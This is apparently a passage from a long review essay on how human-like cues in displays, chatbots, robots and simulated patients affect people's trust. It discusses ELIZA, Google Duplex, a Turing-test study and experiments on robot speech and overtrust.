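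St. John and colleagues go too far in taking this persistence as a sign of naive faith, because the people with plain replay had no other aid and had never seen CHEX. The comparison also isn't a clean test of realism, because CHEX detected changes for users, while plain replay left users to spot them. Marked replay is a fairer comparison, since software detected the changes there too, but its triangles vanished when the replay ended, while the entries in CHEX's table stayed. This difference may explain much of CHEX's advantage. The experiment also had only about seven people per display, and the company that developed CHEX ran it and recruited some of the participants from its own staff.

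CHEX also depends on software that finds the right changes. A real system would miss some, and an operator could easily overtrust a tidy table that left them out, so unrealistic displays can cause miscalibration too.

*Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* (Hegarty, Smallman and Stull, 2012) tested both which weather maps people preferred and how well they used them. Irrelevant variables on a map made students slower and less accurate, but the students still favored complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Experienced meteorologists were just as likely to choose realistic maps, and complex maps also made them slower and less accurate. Expertise evidently doesn't prevent the problem, though favoring such maps a third of the time is a weaker preference than the one Smallman and St. John describe.

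Detail sometimes helps. Stevens and Carlson (2019), in *Is simpler always better?*, had 60 people memorize either a satellite map or a schematic map of an unfamiliar place, then judge directions within it. Those who studied the satellite map were both more confident and more accurate, so at least some of their extra confidence was justified. A preference for simplicity can also mislead. Hegarty (2011), in *The Cognitive Science of Visual-Spatial Displays*, recalls that statisticians long favored bar charts over pie charts, until experiments showed that pie charts were equally good for some tasks and better for others. She concludes that designers should test displays instead of trusting intuition, even an expert's.

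### From displays to imitated people

A radar operator wants to know where the aircraft are, and lifelike pictures get in the way. But vagueness that would ruin a radar display is part of the medical student's task with the chest-pain patient, because real patients hesitate, play down their symptoms and get angry. Smallman and St. John allow for such cases, noting that firefighters in training must learn to deal with smoke, heat and noise.

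The explanation offered for the display experiments also concerns vision, where people overestimate how much they take in from a scene. It would extend to AI that imitates people only if users similarly overestimate how much they can tell from a speaker's manner. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

The finding about merged facts applies better to the simulated patient. When the patient pauses before answering, the pause could represent fear or come from a slow connection, much as one picture of an aircraft could show a turn or a descent. A live log like the one for scripted errors could show the instructor which it was, along with what the patient was supposed to reveal and what it has revealed so far.

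Smallman and St. John also propose caricature as a remedy, which means keeping the features that matter and removing the rest. People performed well with icons drawn this way and liked them. A simulated patient designed this way would keep the fear and evasions but lose the small talk and lifelike skin.

Learners seem to care more about whether an AI patient suits the task than about how human it seems. In *It Talks Like a Patient, But Feels Different* (2026), they judged a patient's realism by whether it matched what they were practicing, not by how natural it sounded, and they wanted a patient for exam rehearsal to behave differently from one for open-ended exploration. *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (2026) found that 14 of 25 students thought their AI patients were unrealistic. They still rated the training package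 about as highly as another one on most points, and the other scored clearly better only for learning from mistakes. The study suggests that students may have found the exercise useful despite finding the patients unrealistic.

These are still opinions, however. If liking a simulator is no proof that it teaches, neither is finding it useful.

### The realists' reply

Realists answer that features that look decorative are often essential to the task. *EmoPatient* (2026), which presents a simulator for practicing end-of-life conversations, treats emotional authenticity as central. A doctor telling someone that treatment has failed is doing more than giving information, and a simulated patient who always took the news calmly would make the practice easier than the real conversation.

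Pico, Evain and colleagues (2026), in *From Realism to Learner Engagement*, favor matching realism to the learning goal, but they also give reasons for high realism. Learners who must keep imagining what is missing have less attention left for the patient. A student who never practices with a weeping father in the room may meet one for the first time during a real resuscitation. Speeding up events can also teach bad decisions, as when a test result that should take 20 minutes arrives in two. StatPearls, by contrast, lists the freedom to speed up or slow down time as an advantage of simulation. The right choice depends on the skill, so a student can skip the wait for a blood test when practicing questions about chest pain but not when learning what to do during that wait.

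Pico and colleagues reply to the realists that any benefit comes from how well the features fit the skill, not from realism itself. This is reasonable but hard to disprove, since a designer can call any realistic feature functional once it turns out to help. To test the claim, designers would have to say beforehand which features the task needs, then train one group with a disputed feature and another without it. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal witnesses, found their testimony smoother and more compressed than real witnesses' testimony. It proposes testing whether such differences in fidelity affect what lawyers learn.

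In practice the two sides agree on a good deal. Even the Air Force's synthetic pilot had no face or voice, because its crews worked by text chat. On the other side, *MedEasy* (2026) judges simulated patients by the work they make possible, but still calls for human actors or real clinical encounters when learning depends on in-person responses or responsibility for a patient.

Realists and those who put the task first disagree about what to do when nobody knows which features matter, which is common. Stewart and colleagues warn that trainers can't look up the cues a flying task requires, and that the experts they consult usually know more about flying than about training. A realist would copy as much as possible, in case a designer removes something the trainee needs. Someone who puts the task first would start with a plain simulation and add a feature only after finding that trainees struggle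 without it. The plain version is easier for an instructor to interpret, but if nobody tests trainees on the real task, a missing feature may go unnoticed until one of them treats a real patient.

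## Whether machines should pass for people

Realists and their critics both judge human imitation by how well it trains people. Others object to machines that pass for people even when the imitation is useful, because they think such machines are designed to deceive. Designers who disagree say human-likeness is a tool that does harm only when it leads people to expect more than the system can do.

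Mistaking a machine for a person is a different error from misjudging its skills. A receptionist, for example, can mistake a program for a human caller without overestimating what the program can do.

### ELIZA and the illusion of understanding

The objection dates from one of the first chatbots. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that used simple rules to hold typed conversations in English. It scanned each sentence for keywords and chose the one its programmer had ranked highest. It then used a template for that keyword to split the sentence into parts and put some of them into a stock reply, so that "You are very helpful" came back as "What makes you think I am very helpful". If it found no keyword, it returned to something the user had said earlier or printed a neutral remark such as "Please go on".

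ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can ask very basic questions without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption, and also credits the therapist with knowledge, insight and reasoning. ELIZA's users credited the program with the same qualities, though it had almost none of them.

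Some of ELIZA's users were very hard to convince that it was not human. Weizenbaum (1966) concluded that a program can easily create an "illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility", and saw a danger in this. People who base important decisions on a computer's output have to judge how far to believe it, as ELIZA's users did.

Weizenbaum also described how the illusion could survive mistakes. People explain away a partner's odd reply, and may even think more highly of the partner because of it. If the excuses become too strained, the image can collapse. Trust that behaved like this would stay too high through a series of errors and then drop suddenly, perhaps too far.

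All this rested on informal observation. Weizenbaum suggested making ELIZA's replies steadily worse to find out when people stopped believing in it, but in his 1966 paper he didn't count how many people the program fooled or test whether they relied on it for anything.

*The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes a 1976 book in which Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make judicial decisions or psychiatric judgments, even if they sometimes reach the right answer. This later objection goes beyond credibility. It applies even to a machine that deserves people's trust, so better calibration would not resolve it.

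### From human cues to misplaced reliance

Critics have since built a fuller case for restricting human imitation. It has six steps:

1. Designers give a system human cues, such as a voice, a name or the word "I". (Empirical)
2. The cues lead people to respond to the system as if it had a mind. (Empirical)
3. People then credit it with understanding, good judgment or concern for them. (Empirical)
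4. As a result, they rely on it for things it does badly. (Empirical)
5. A company that adds the cues knowing this is deceiving its users. (Partly moral)
6. The law should restrict such designs. (Moral and political)

*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists 19 kinds of cues that can make an AI seem human, from the word "I" to remarks like "I feel lonely when you're not around". Designers don't choose all of these cues, because language models learn from human writing. The paper cites a finding that a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contain remarks that would be oddly human coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a movie.

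*Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, holds companies responsible for how human their chatbots seem. It argues that companies already pay contractors to help reduce abusive output, so they could also pay to make chatbots less human-like. The cues they could remove include "um", "uh" and pauses that suggest thought.

Good evidence now shows that a program can pass for a person, at least briefly. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then pick out the person. By guessing, they would have chosen the program half the time. They chose GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, in 73 percent of games when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36 percent when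 it was instructed only to convince the interrogator it was human. They chose a version of ELIZA in 23 percent.

The same model scored 73 percent in one case and 36 percent in the other, which supports the critics' claim that passing for human is partly a design decision. But the interrogators didn't have to rely on anything the program told them, so the games aren't evidence of misplaced reliance.

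People can also respond to a system as if it had a mind even when they know it is a machine. Public Citizen argues that clear labels do not prevent this. *The Embodied Hijack* argues that the response is normal, and that knowledge alone doesn't stop it, because human minds developed in surroundings where the signs of an agent reliably came from living agents.

People who infer that a speaker has a mind may next infer that it has ability. This is sensible when the speaker is human, since someone who talks fluently about a refund policy has usually read it. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which people judged voice assistants with human-like fluency to be more intelligent and competent, and were more willing to give them tasks. They also note that users may expect an assistant to understand language when it is retrieving prepared responses.

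Calibration depends most on whether people then rely on a system where they shouldn't, and this is harder to establish. Giving an assistant more tasks is a mistake only if it does them badly, so experiments on robots, machine teammates and chatbots have to compare what people accept with what is correct.

Akbulut and colleagues accept this. They do not object to trust that is "well-calibrated" to a system's ability, but they object to developers encouraging trust based on feelings of closeness. They have good reason to distinguish the two. If a system gets worse, trust based on its track record should fall, but trust based on warmth may not, because the system can stay just as warm.

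The moral argument does not depend entirely on misplaced reliance. According to Akbulut and colleagues, failing to disclose that a system is an AI does some harm in itself, because people make decisions without knowing what they are dealing with. They describe larger social harms, such as people abandoning difficult human relationships for easy artificial ones, as hypothetical.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went much further, calling in a 2023 essay for laws against making "counterfeit people" or passing them along, according to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. He wanted technology companies to mark artificial people much as banks mark currency, with severe penalties for removing the marks. Forged notes make people suspicious of real ones, and artificial people could similarly make people suspicious of one another, even if no one overrates a machine.

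Some readers of Daily Nous thought this conflicted with Dennett's own philosophy. Dennett had long argued that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that people can predict its behavior by assuming it does. These readers asked why an artificial person should count as counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as real. Others replied that Dennett never held that having beliefs makes something a person. That reply seems right. A supervisor might find it easier to predict an AI support agent by thinking of it as "wanting" to close a case, but it doesn't follow that the agent should pass for a human clerk.

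### Matching human-likeness to ability

Defenders of human-likeness point first to its uses. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (Festerling and Siraj, 2022) describes devices with microphones shaped like ears and speakers shaped like mouths, which give people an immediate idea of how to use them. In this case, people learn something true about the machine from its human features.

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanizing Machines* that research on language models treats human-likeness mainly as a hazard and gives designers little guidance. They sort human cues into four kinds: perceptual, such as a face; linguistic, such as "maybe" or "please"; behavioral, such as adapting to the user; and cognitive, such as expressing uncertainty or correcting oneself. They recommend that designers adjust these cues to the system's purpose and users, and include clear signals that it isn't human.

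In their account, the overall strength of the cues is a quantity, α, that designers can turn up or down to match the system's competence. If *c* is competence on the same scale, the aim is

$$\alpha = c.$$

When α is greater than *c*, the system seems more capable than it is. When α is smaller, people may underrate it.

This view is most persuasive for cues that carry information. An agent that says "I'm not sure" sounds more human than one that states every answer flatly. If it says so mainly when it is likely to be wrong, it also helps people decide what to check. The plain confidence labels that Fregosi and colleagues tested helped in the same way when the labels fitted the advice. A rule against everything human-like would remove helpful signals along with misleading ones.

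Making a system seem mechanical can also mislead people. *Six misconceptions about large language models* says that some people mistake fluent, capable performance for proof of a mind, while others mistake the lack of a body or human experience for proof that a model understands nothing. The second group could easily reject a model's good work.

No single setting of α can match a system's competence at every task, because that competence varies. The support agent, for example, handles nearly every change of address correctly but only half its refund disputes. A calm voice that suits the address changes will lead customers to expect too much on refunds. Designers could vary the cues by task, for example by having the agent express doubt about refunds and offer a human clerk, but then the warning matters more than the overall level of human-likeness.

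Xiao and colleagues also cite evidence that people feel discomfort or reject a system when it is less capable than its appearance suggests. Disappointment may lead users to lower their trust, but only if they notice the failure. They would notice within seconds that a robot with a lifelike face can't follow a simple question, while a caller may never find out that a pleasant support agent quoted the wrong policy.

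Imitation can also hide ability, which a rule against overpromising doesn't cover. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment mostly explained their choices by style and the flow of conversation, and rarely by knowledge or reasoning. When they judged someone human for lacking knowledge that any AI should have, they tended to be right. To pass, a program therefore has to appear unable to answer many questions that it can answer.

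Peter, Riemer and West (2025) take a position between the two camps in *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*. They use the term "anthropomorphic seduction" for the pull of systems that convincingly imitate human communication but lack real empathy or social understanding. They think it is now pointless to tell people to resist treating these systems as human, because the systems do display human-like qualities.

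Peter, West and Riemer (2025) also see benefits. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, they mention tutors that ask students personalized questions and chatbots that explain legal or medical information at each person's level. They want the law to require disclosure, as the European Union's AI Act does, but think it won't be enough. They also propose a test of human-likeness, because existing tests of language models measure knowledge and intelligence instead. The University of Sydney's *With AI, instead of super intelligence, we've created super communicators* (2025) compares the test's ratings to film ratings.

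A human-likeness rating could warn people how persuasive a chatbot might be. It would be less useful to a contact-center supervisor, because two chatbots with the same score could differ greatly in how often they handle refunds correctly. To find out whether human-like cues make users overestimate a chatbot's competence, someone would have to measure both the cues and the competence, then learn how much competence users infer from those cues.

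Little research connects the measured effects of human-like chatbots on users to specific advice for designers. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 ethical studies of human-like chatbots based on language models and found that most concentrated on risks and few made this connection. The review also cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' responses, including trust, and that the effect varied with the cue and the task. The small average effect is a reason to doubt the most alarming claims about human-likeness, but it doesn't show whether the added trust was deserved.

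It also matters who decides how humanlike a system should be. A company that profits from engagement has a reason to make a system more humanlike than its abilities justify, and Ferrario and colleagues note that the harm may fall on users and institutions rather than the company. The design view works best when designers have to live with the results, as a medical school does when its graduates treat patients.

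### Google Duplex

The dispute became public in 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a service that phoned businesses to book appointments for its customers. Bloomberg News' *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) reported that Google presented one conversation with a hair salon receptionist and another with a restaurant employee. Duplex's voice imitated the "ums" and "hmms" of human speech.

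On the telephone, an "um" is useful because it shows the listener that the line isn't dead and a reply is coming. But "One moment, please" would show the same thing without suggesting that a person was thinking, so the "ums" were optional.

The people who answered the phone were the most likely to be misled, since they could have mistaken Duplex for a human caller. The customer who wanted the haircut had asked a digital assistant to book it and knew a machine would make the call. Whether the customer should rely on Duplex depended on how often it got the booking right, and the "ums" gave no information about that.

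Duplex's abilities were narrow. According to Scientific American, Google had to program each kind of call separately. Duplex could tell a restaurant how many people were coming and whether any were vegetarian, and could tell a hair salon whether the client wanted a man's or a woman's cut. It couldn't call a dentist or a nail salon. A receptionist who took Duplex for a human could reasonably have expected it to discuss an allergy to hair dye. People watching the demonstration could have made a bigger mistake by concluding from two smooth conversations that Google's machine could phone anyone about anything.

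Google responded within days. The Irish News' *Google's AI phone calling software will not pretend to be human* (2018) quotes a spokesman who called the demonstration an early one and promised a product "with disclosure built-in". By late June the plans were more specific. Nakashima (2018) reported in *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* that the caller would identify itself as an automated assistant at the start and disclose that it was recording, and that human operators would stand by.

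Duplex's introduction disclosed that the caller was automated, and the operators offered some protection if Duplex ran into trouble. Google could make both changes without removing the "ums". A receptionist who heard "automated assistant" still wouldn't know which questions the caller could answer. Duplex would have had to add something like "I can book a time, but I can't discuss treatments".

### Identity, feelings and skills

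Arguments about imitation often fail to distinguish between hiding that the speaker is a machine, implying feelings it may lack, and implying skills it lacks. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, a review of concerns about chatbots used for therapy, includes all three. Patients might think they are talking to a real person, believe that the chatbot cares about them, or expect treatment it can't provide because it is called a "therapist".

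A system can do any of these without the others:

| System | Hides that it is a machine | Implies feelings | Implies skills it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplex as first shown | Yes | Hardly | Possibly, beyond the calls it could handle |
| ELIZA, when users know it is a program | No | Yes, as in "I am sorry to hear you are depressed" | Yes, understanding |
| Labeled companion chatbot | No | Yes | Only if it seems able to do more than it can, such as handle a crisis |
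| Simulated patient whose nature is known | No | Yes, as part of a performance | Possibly, if its reactions seem more realistic than they are |

Imitating a person directly affects calibration only through the skills the imitation implies. A companion chatbot could be completely accurate about its abilities and still profess an affection it may not feel. Someone might reasonably condemn that, but the user's trust in the chatbot's abilities could still be well calibrated.

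The other two can affect calibration indirectly. A caller who thinks a support agent is human will assume it has roughly a human clerk's abilities, and so may expect too much common sense or too little speed in searching thousands of records. An agent that seems to care may also seem more likely to help, though its skills are the same. Akbulut and colleagues worry about people who bring a mental health crisis to a chatbot whose replies are usually suitable but go wrong at a bad moment.

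An AI standardized patient raises fewer of these problems if students know what it is. Its fear is a performance, like that of the human actors it replaces, so a student may feel sorry for it without being deceived. Dennett proposed banning artificial people who pass for real, and a clearly marked training partner would seem to fall outside that ban.

Students who practice with a simulated patient rely on it to react as a real patient would. They don't rely on it for medical knowledge, which the patient appears to lack even though the underlying model may have plenty. If the patient's distress is convincing, a student may assume that its other reactions are equally accurate, and learn the wrong lesson when the program responds unrealistically to a question.

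## Do people credit human-like robots and machine teammates with skills they lack?

This mistake is easy to look for in robots, because a robot's conversation has little to do with its physical skill. A robot that can chat about basketball is no better at carrying a plate. If people expect it to carry the plate better after hearing it chat, they are crediting it with a skill they have seen no evidence of.

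Several experiments suggest people credit human-like robots and machine teammates with skills they lack, at least a little. Very few have compared people's trust with what the machine could do, so most can't show whether that trust was well calibrated.

### Small talk and a dropped meal

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, made eight videos of a robot fetching a microwave meal from a kitchen while an actor washed dishes. The robot succeeded in half of the videos, and in the other half it dropped the meal on the floor and didn't acknowledge the accident. In some videos it was silent, and in others it made small talk ("Did you watch game 6 of the NBA finals?"), gave warnings ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards") or did both.

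Each of 186 people watched two of the videos and rated each robot's ability to do 14 household jobs, such as doing laundry and taking out the trash, on a scale from 1 to 7. Silent robots averaged 4.35 and speaking robots 4.74. When people had to choose between their two robots, they picked speaking robots as more physically capable 60 percent of the time. Success with the meal raised ratings about three times as much as speech did. Robots that succeeded averaged 5.30, and robots that failed averaged 4.04.

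The silent and speaking robots had the same physical abilities, so people can't have been right about both. But Cha and colleagues assessed only perceived capability, not calibration, because they did not measure how well the robot could do the 14 jobs. Speech may have made people overrate it, or silence may have made them underrate it. There is some reason to suspect overrating, at least among people who saw the robot succeed. The researchers used videos partly because the real robot was too unreliable at the task to perform it live, and a viewer who saw one clean run could not have known that.

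The list of jobs also makes the result harder to interpret. It includes child care and acting as an alarm system, and a robot that can talk might be better at both. Cha and colleagues report only the average over all 14 jobs, so part of the 0.39-point increase could reflect correct inferences.

In a smaller experiment, Cha and colleagues showed 14 people the same robot taking either 2.3 minutes or half that time to fetch the meal. The faster version raised the average rating from 3.66 to 4.00, which was not a significant difference. Viewers noticed the difference in speed, but Cha and colleagues conclude that they didn't take it as a sign of overall ability, whereas they read too much into speech. This contrast is weaker than the researchers suggest. The two increases are almost the same size, 0.34 points for speed and 0.39 for speech, and the speed result may have fallen short of significance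 because the experiment had so few participants.

People's trust in a robot may depend on how it looks as well as how it speaks. In *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) asked about trusting robots with valuables, passwords, pets and children. As the title states, a human-like body affected people's trust, but the robot's apparent gender did not.

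### Why warnings made expectations more realistic

Small talk raised ratings more than warnings did when the robot succeeded, but not when it failed:

| Average rating of physical capability | Robot succeeded | Robot dropped the meal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 5.18 | 4.14 | 1.04 |
| Small talk | 5.59 | 3.93 | 1.66 |

The likely reason is that people learn about the robot's abilities from its warnings. "Be careful, I'm going to move backwards" suggests that the robot may not avoid someone standing behind it. Participants told Cha and colleagues that the warnings "revealed its limitations". A remark about basketball gives listeners no information about how well the robot can grip a tray, so they have to guess. They are used to hearing people chat about basketball, and people can carry a meal easily, so they probably assume the robot can too.

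When the chatty robot dropped the meal, it failed at something people had assumed it could do. Participants also thought it odd that a robot with such human-like speech did not mention the accident. Those who had heard warnings were less surprised by the drop, even if the robot had also made small talk. This suggests that designers can keep the small talk if they add information about the robot's limits. However, several participants found the warnings tiresome, and operators who stop listening to them won't learn those limits.

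The comments support this explanation better than the statistics do. The crossover in the table's averages was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. A smaller drop in ratings is also not necessarily more realistic. If a robot that drops one meal is likely to drop many more, people should lower their opinion of it a lot.

Using videos also limits what the experiment can show about operators. The viewers had nothing at stake and couldn't test the robots. Most had little experience with robots, and they judged each one after a single short run. A warehouse supervisor who watches the same robot hundreds of times has far better evidence of its abilities than how it talks, although first impressions could still determine how closely the supervisor watches.

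### When speech covers a fault

Speech may also keep people from losing trust in a robot that makes mistakes. Krantz, Balkenius and Johansson (2022), in *Using Speech to Reduce Loss of Trust in Humanoid Social Robots*, showed 227 people videos of Epi, a robot with a movable head. When someone presented an object, a working Epi turned to look at it for about a second, while a faulty Epi looked in a random direction. In one experiment Epi then played a recording of facts about the object, and in the other it stayed silent.

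People rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100, once after seeing a picture of the robot and again after the video. The fault significantly reduced trust in the silent robot but not in the speaking one. People also rated the speaking robot as more intelligent. Even when it looked the wrong way, it scored 3.93, compared with 3.31 for a silent robot that worked properly.

The two experiments don't establish that speech hid the fault, because viewers also heard different descriptions of the robot's job. People who saw the speaking robot were told that it was meant to answer children's questions in a classroom, and that the researchers were comparing voices. People who saw the silent one were told that it was reporting what it saw to an unseen operator. Looking the wrong way is a serious fault in a robot that reports what it sees, but it hardly matters in one that answers questions. Viewers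 may have forgiven the speaking robot because its fault was less relevant to its job, which would be good calibration.

The researchers had recorded all of Epi's behavior in advance, so the robot had not recognized anything. But because its speech was also about the object on display, a viewer could reasonably infer that Epi had recognized the object despite looking away. Krantz and colleagues acknowledge that the different stories and the content of the speech could have affected their results. They measured only how much people said they trusted the robot and did not test whether that trust was deserved.

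*What Am I?* (Ali, Green and Iqbal, 2024) separated fluency from ability more cleanly. Sixty people played three rounds of a guessing game in person with NAO, a small humanoid robot. NAO described an animal and the player named it. The competent version of NAO confirmed the right answer, while the incompetent version rejected it and named the wrong animal. NAO spoke correct English to half the players and made grammatical mistakes with the rest, such as "What I am?" instead of "What am I?".

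Both grammar and accuracy affected how intelligent and reliable the robot seemed. Accuracy mattered more to whether players thought it was a good teammate and whether it met their expectations. Bad grammar doesn't affect whether a robot can tell one animal from another, so players who marked down a competent robot for its grammar were probably underrating it. Their reaction was understandable, since faulty grammar can be a sign of faulty software. But a designer who gives a machine clumsy speech to make it seem more human should expect people to think less of its other abilities.

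Ali and colleagues chose grammatical mistakes because players might have taken stutters and hesitations for malfunctions. Anyone scripting errors for a training partner faces the same choice, and hesitation is one of the most obvious human traits to imitate.

These findings matter more for robots that run on large language models. Such a robot can speak fluently about cooking whether or not it can hold a pan. If good and bad robots speak equally well, people can't use fluency to tell them apart, and anyone who still treats it as a sign of skill will overrate the bad ones.

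### Taking advice from a natural voice

People's ratings of a robot don't necessarily show how much they rely on it. In *Influence of Robots' Voice Naturalness on Trust and Compliance*, Becker, Braach and colleagues (2025) had 68 people play Battleship, a game in which players guess where ships are hidden on a grid, with a robot assistant that had either a natural or a mechanical voice. The researchers had chosen the voices in an earlier test with 60 people. They recorded how often players took the robot's advice and how quickly they responded.

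Players were more likely to rely on the robot with the natural voice, even after it had repeatedly given bad advice. But the voice had no direct effect on trust, and Becker and colleagues conclude that natural voices might not lead to over-reliance. They also note that natural voices are easier to understand, which could lead people to follow advice without thinking more highly of the robot.

The game may explain some of this. A Battleship player often has little reason to prefer one untested square to another, so following a poor adviser does no harm unless its advice is worse than a guess. A supervisor approving a refund, by contrast, has a policy to check. The experiment is good evidence that a voice can affect compliance, but a weak test of whether it makes people abandon sound judgments. A better test would measure how often people accept right and wrong advice from each voice. That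 would show whether the voice changed their ability to tell good advice from bad or only their readiness to accept advice.

The trust people report can even contradict how they act. Romeo and Torre compared a robot's default voice with a state-of-the-art synthetic one. People trusted the robot more with the newer voice while playing a game with it, but indicated the opposite in questionnaires. *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropmorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which a human-like appearance made people report more trust in a virtual game adviser but didn't change how they acted on its advice. In both cases, a company that surveyed its users would have drawn the wrong conclusion about their behavior.

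When people can see how well a machine performs, its performance usually seems to matter more than its human-likeness. *How Voice and Helpfulness Shape Perceptions in Human-Agent Teams* (2023) describes a three-round puzzle game in which people asked for more advice from agents that gave good advice, regardless of how human the agents seemed. It also cites a 2011 meta-analysis in which Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of many experiments and found that a robot's personality and human-likeness had almost no association with trust compared with its performance.

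This is reassuring about a robot that drops things in front of its owner, but less so about a support agent whose mistakes callers can't see. They have to judge the agent by something else, such as how pleasant its voice is.

Studies of whether people obey human-like robots more readily also have mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reports that Agrawal and Williams found people more often obeyed a robot security guard when they perceived it as more human-like. But several experiments that varied a robot's human-likeness found no significant effect on compliance. Because the security-guard result depends on how human the robot seemed to each person, feeling inclined to obey the robot may instead have led people to see it as more human.

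### A car called Iris

The best-known evidence in favor of human-likeness comes from a driving-simulator study, *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), which assigned 100 people to one of three cars. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could steer and control its own speed, while an experimenter explained its features and described what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but it was named Iris, had a female identity and gave much the same explanations in a recorded human voice.

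Near the end of the second drive, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. Waytz and colleagues had designed the crash to be almost impossible to avoid and clearly the other driver's fault. They reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer, so they measured how much each person's heart rate rose and had 42 students rate from videos how startled each person looked.

People with Iris were calmer than people with the plain self-driving car, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on the combined measure. But the two groups' answers to questions about trust did not differ significantly. When Waytz and colleagues combined those answers with the physical measures, people with Iris scored about half a standard deviation higher. The effect of the name and voice on trust therefore depends heavily on counting calmness in a crash as trust. A familiar voice might calm people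 without making them think the car drives better.

People did think Iris was better than the plain car at sensing its surroundings and anticipating events. This may have been due to what the voice said. A car that announces what is about to happen seems able to predict it, even if a human voice adds nothing to its sensors. With the plain car, the experimenter gave people the same information. A mechanical voice reading the same script would have been a useful comparison.

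This experiment measured how much people trusted the self-driving cars, but not whether that trust was calibrated. Both cars had the same abilities, and the researchers never made either one drive badly. In one respect people judged Iris more accurately, because they blamed it less than the plain car for a crash that wasn't its fault. But nobody knows whether they would also have excused Iris for a crash it caused. With either car, people looked away from the simulator less than 3 percent of the time, which left little room to see whether Iris's name and voice made them more careless.

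Waytz and colleagues argue that a self-driving car is of little use if people won't let it drive. That is a good argument if the car drives well and people doubt it. But a name and a voice would increase trust in a bad car just as much, and the buyer couldn't tell from the voice how well the car drives.

### Trust that survives errors

To test whether human-likeness interferes with calibration, researchers have to vary how well the machine performs and see whether trust changes with it. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments that did this. People received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable.

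People lost less trust in the more human-like agents as the advice got worse. De Visser and colleagues call this trust resilience. The effect was stronger when people were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the agents used human-like behavior to repair trust. Cohen and colleagues, describing the same work, give apologies as an example of such behavior and add that people at first trusted the less human-looking agents more.

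Whether resilient trust is desirable depends on how the machine's performance changes. In a hypothetical example, an adviser's accuracy falls from 90 to 40 percent. Trust in a computer, measured on the same scale, falls from 90 to 50, while trust in an avatar falls from 80 to 70. The avatar is undertrusted by 10 points at first but overtrusted by 30 at the end, while the computer ends up overtrusted by only 10.

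Suppose instead that the adviser's accuracy never changed and people had just seen a few unlucky mistakes in a row. Trust in the computer would then be 40 points too low, and trust in the avatar only 20. The same reluctance to lose trust in the avatar that hid a real decline would have limited people's overreaction to bad luck.

In the actual experiments the advice did get worse, so persistent trust was a disadvantage once it exceeded the advice's reliability. These experiments come closer to testing calibration than those with Iris or the dropped meal, because they compare trust with a known change in quality. But the effect may be fragile. A later replication attempt, in which 60 people guessed the meanings of foreign words, found little evidence of trust resilience for any agent.

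Resilient trust would be a particular problem for someone who supervises a support agent over months. If a human-like voice slows the supervisor's reaction when an update makes the agent worse, callers get wrong answers for longer.

### Overtrust without a human-like machine

People can overtrust machines that hardly resemble them. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants first saw how a guide robot, which was not built to pass for a person, behaved in an ordinary task. Artificial smoke and a fire alarm then created an apparent emergency, and participants chose whether to follow the robot's directions.

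According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), people questioned a robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its instructions toward a darkened room blocked by furniture. This is more direct evidence of overtrust than a trust rating, because people acted on plainly bad directions.

Human-likeness can't explain much of that behavior. It might instead come from urgency, the robot's official role, or a belief that nobody would install emergency equipment that didn't work. Participants may also have assumed that a university experiment wouldn't put them in real danger. To show that a humanoid guide's face or voice had misled people into following it into the same dark room, an experiment would need to compare it with a plain robot that made the same errors.

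The evacuation experiment also suggests that simulations and videos may not show how people would respond to a robot in a real emergency. In earlier simulated studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. When there was smoke in the corridor, the robot's earlier mistakes did not deter participants. Cha and colleagues' viewers rated a robot much lower for dropping a meal on video, but they might be less critical of it during a real emergency, such as a kitchen fire.

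### How drone crews talked about their pilot

The participants who came closest to real operators were in Cohen and colleagues' simulated drone experiment. Each of the 22 crews had a human navigator, a human photographer and a supposedly synthetic pilot, secretly played by a person who failed on purpose at set points. The 44 navigators and photographers were students and local residents, not trained crews, but they depended on the pilot to do their own jobs and worked with it for ten 40-minute missions over two long sessions.

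Cohen and colleagues examined whether the crews' wording reflected how they saw the pilot. Two experimenters read the chat as it happened and marked a message as humanizing if it called the pilot "he", "she" or "they", referred to the pilot's feelings, or included "please" or "sorry". They marked it as objectifying if it used "it" or "synthetic agent". If such a measure were reliable, an instructor could use it to track changes in trust without interrupting the crew for a questionnaire.

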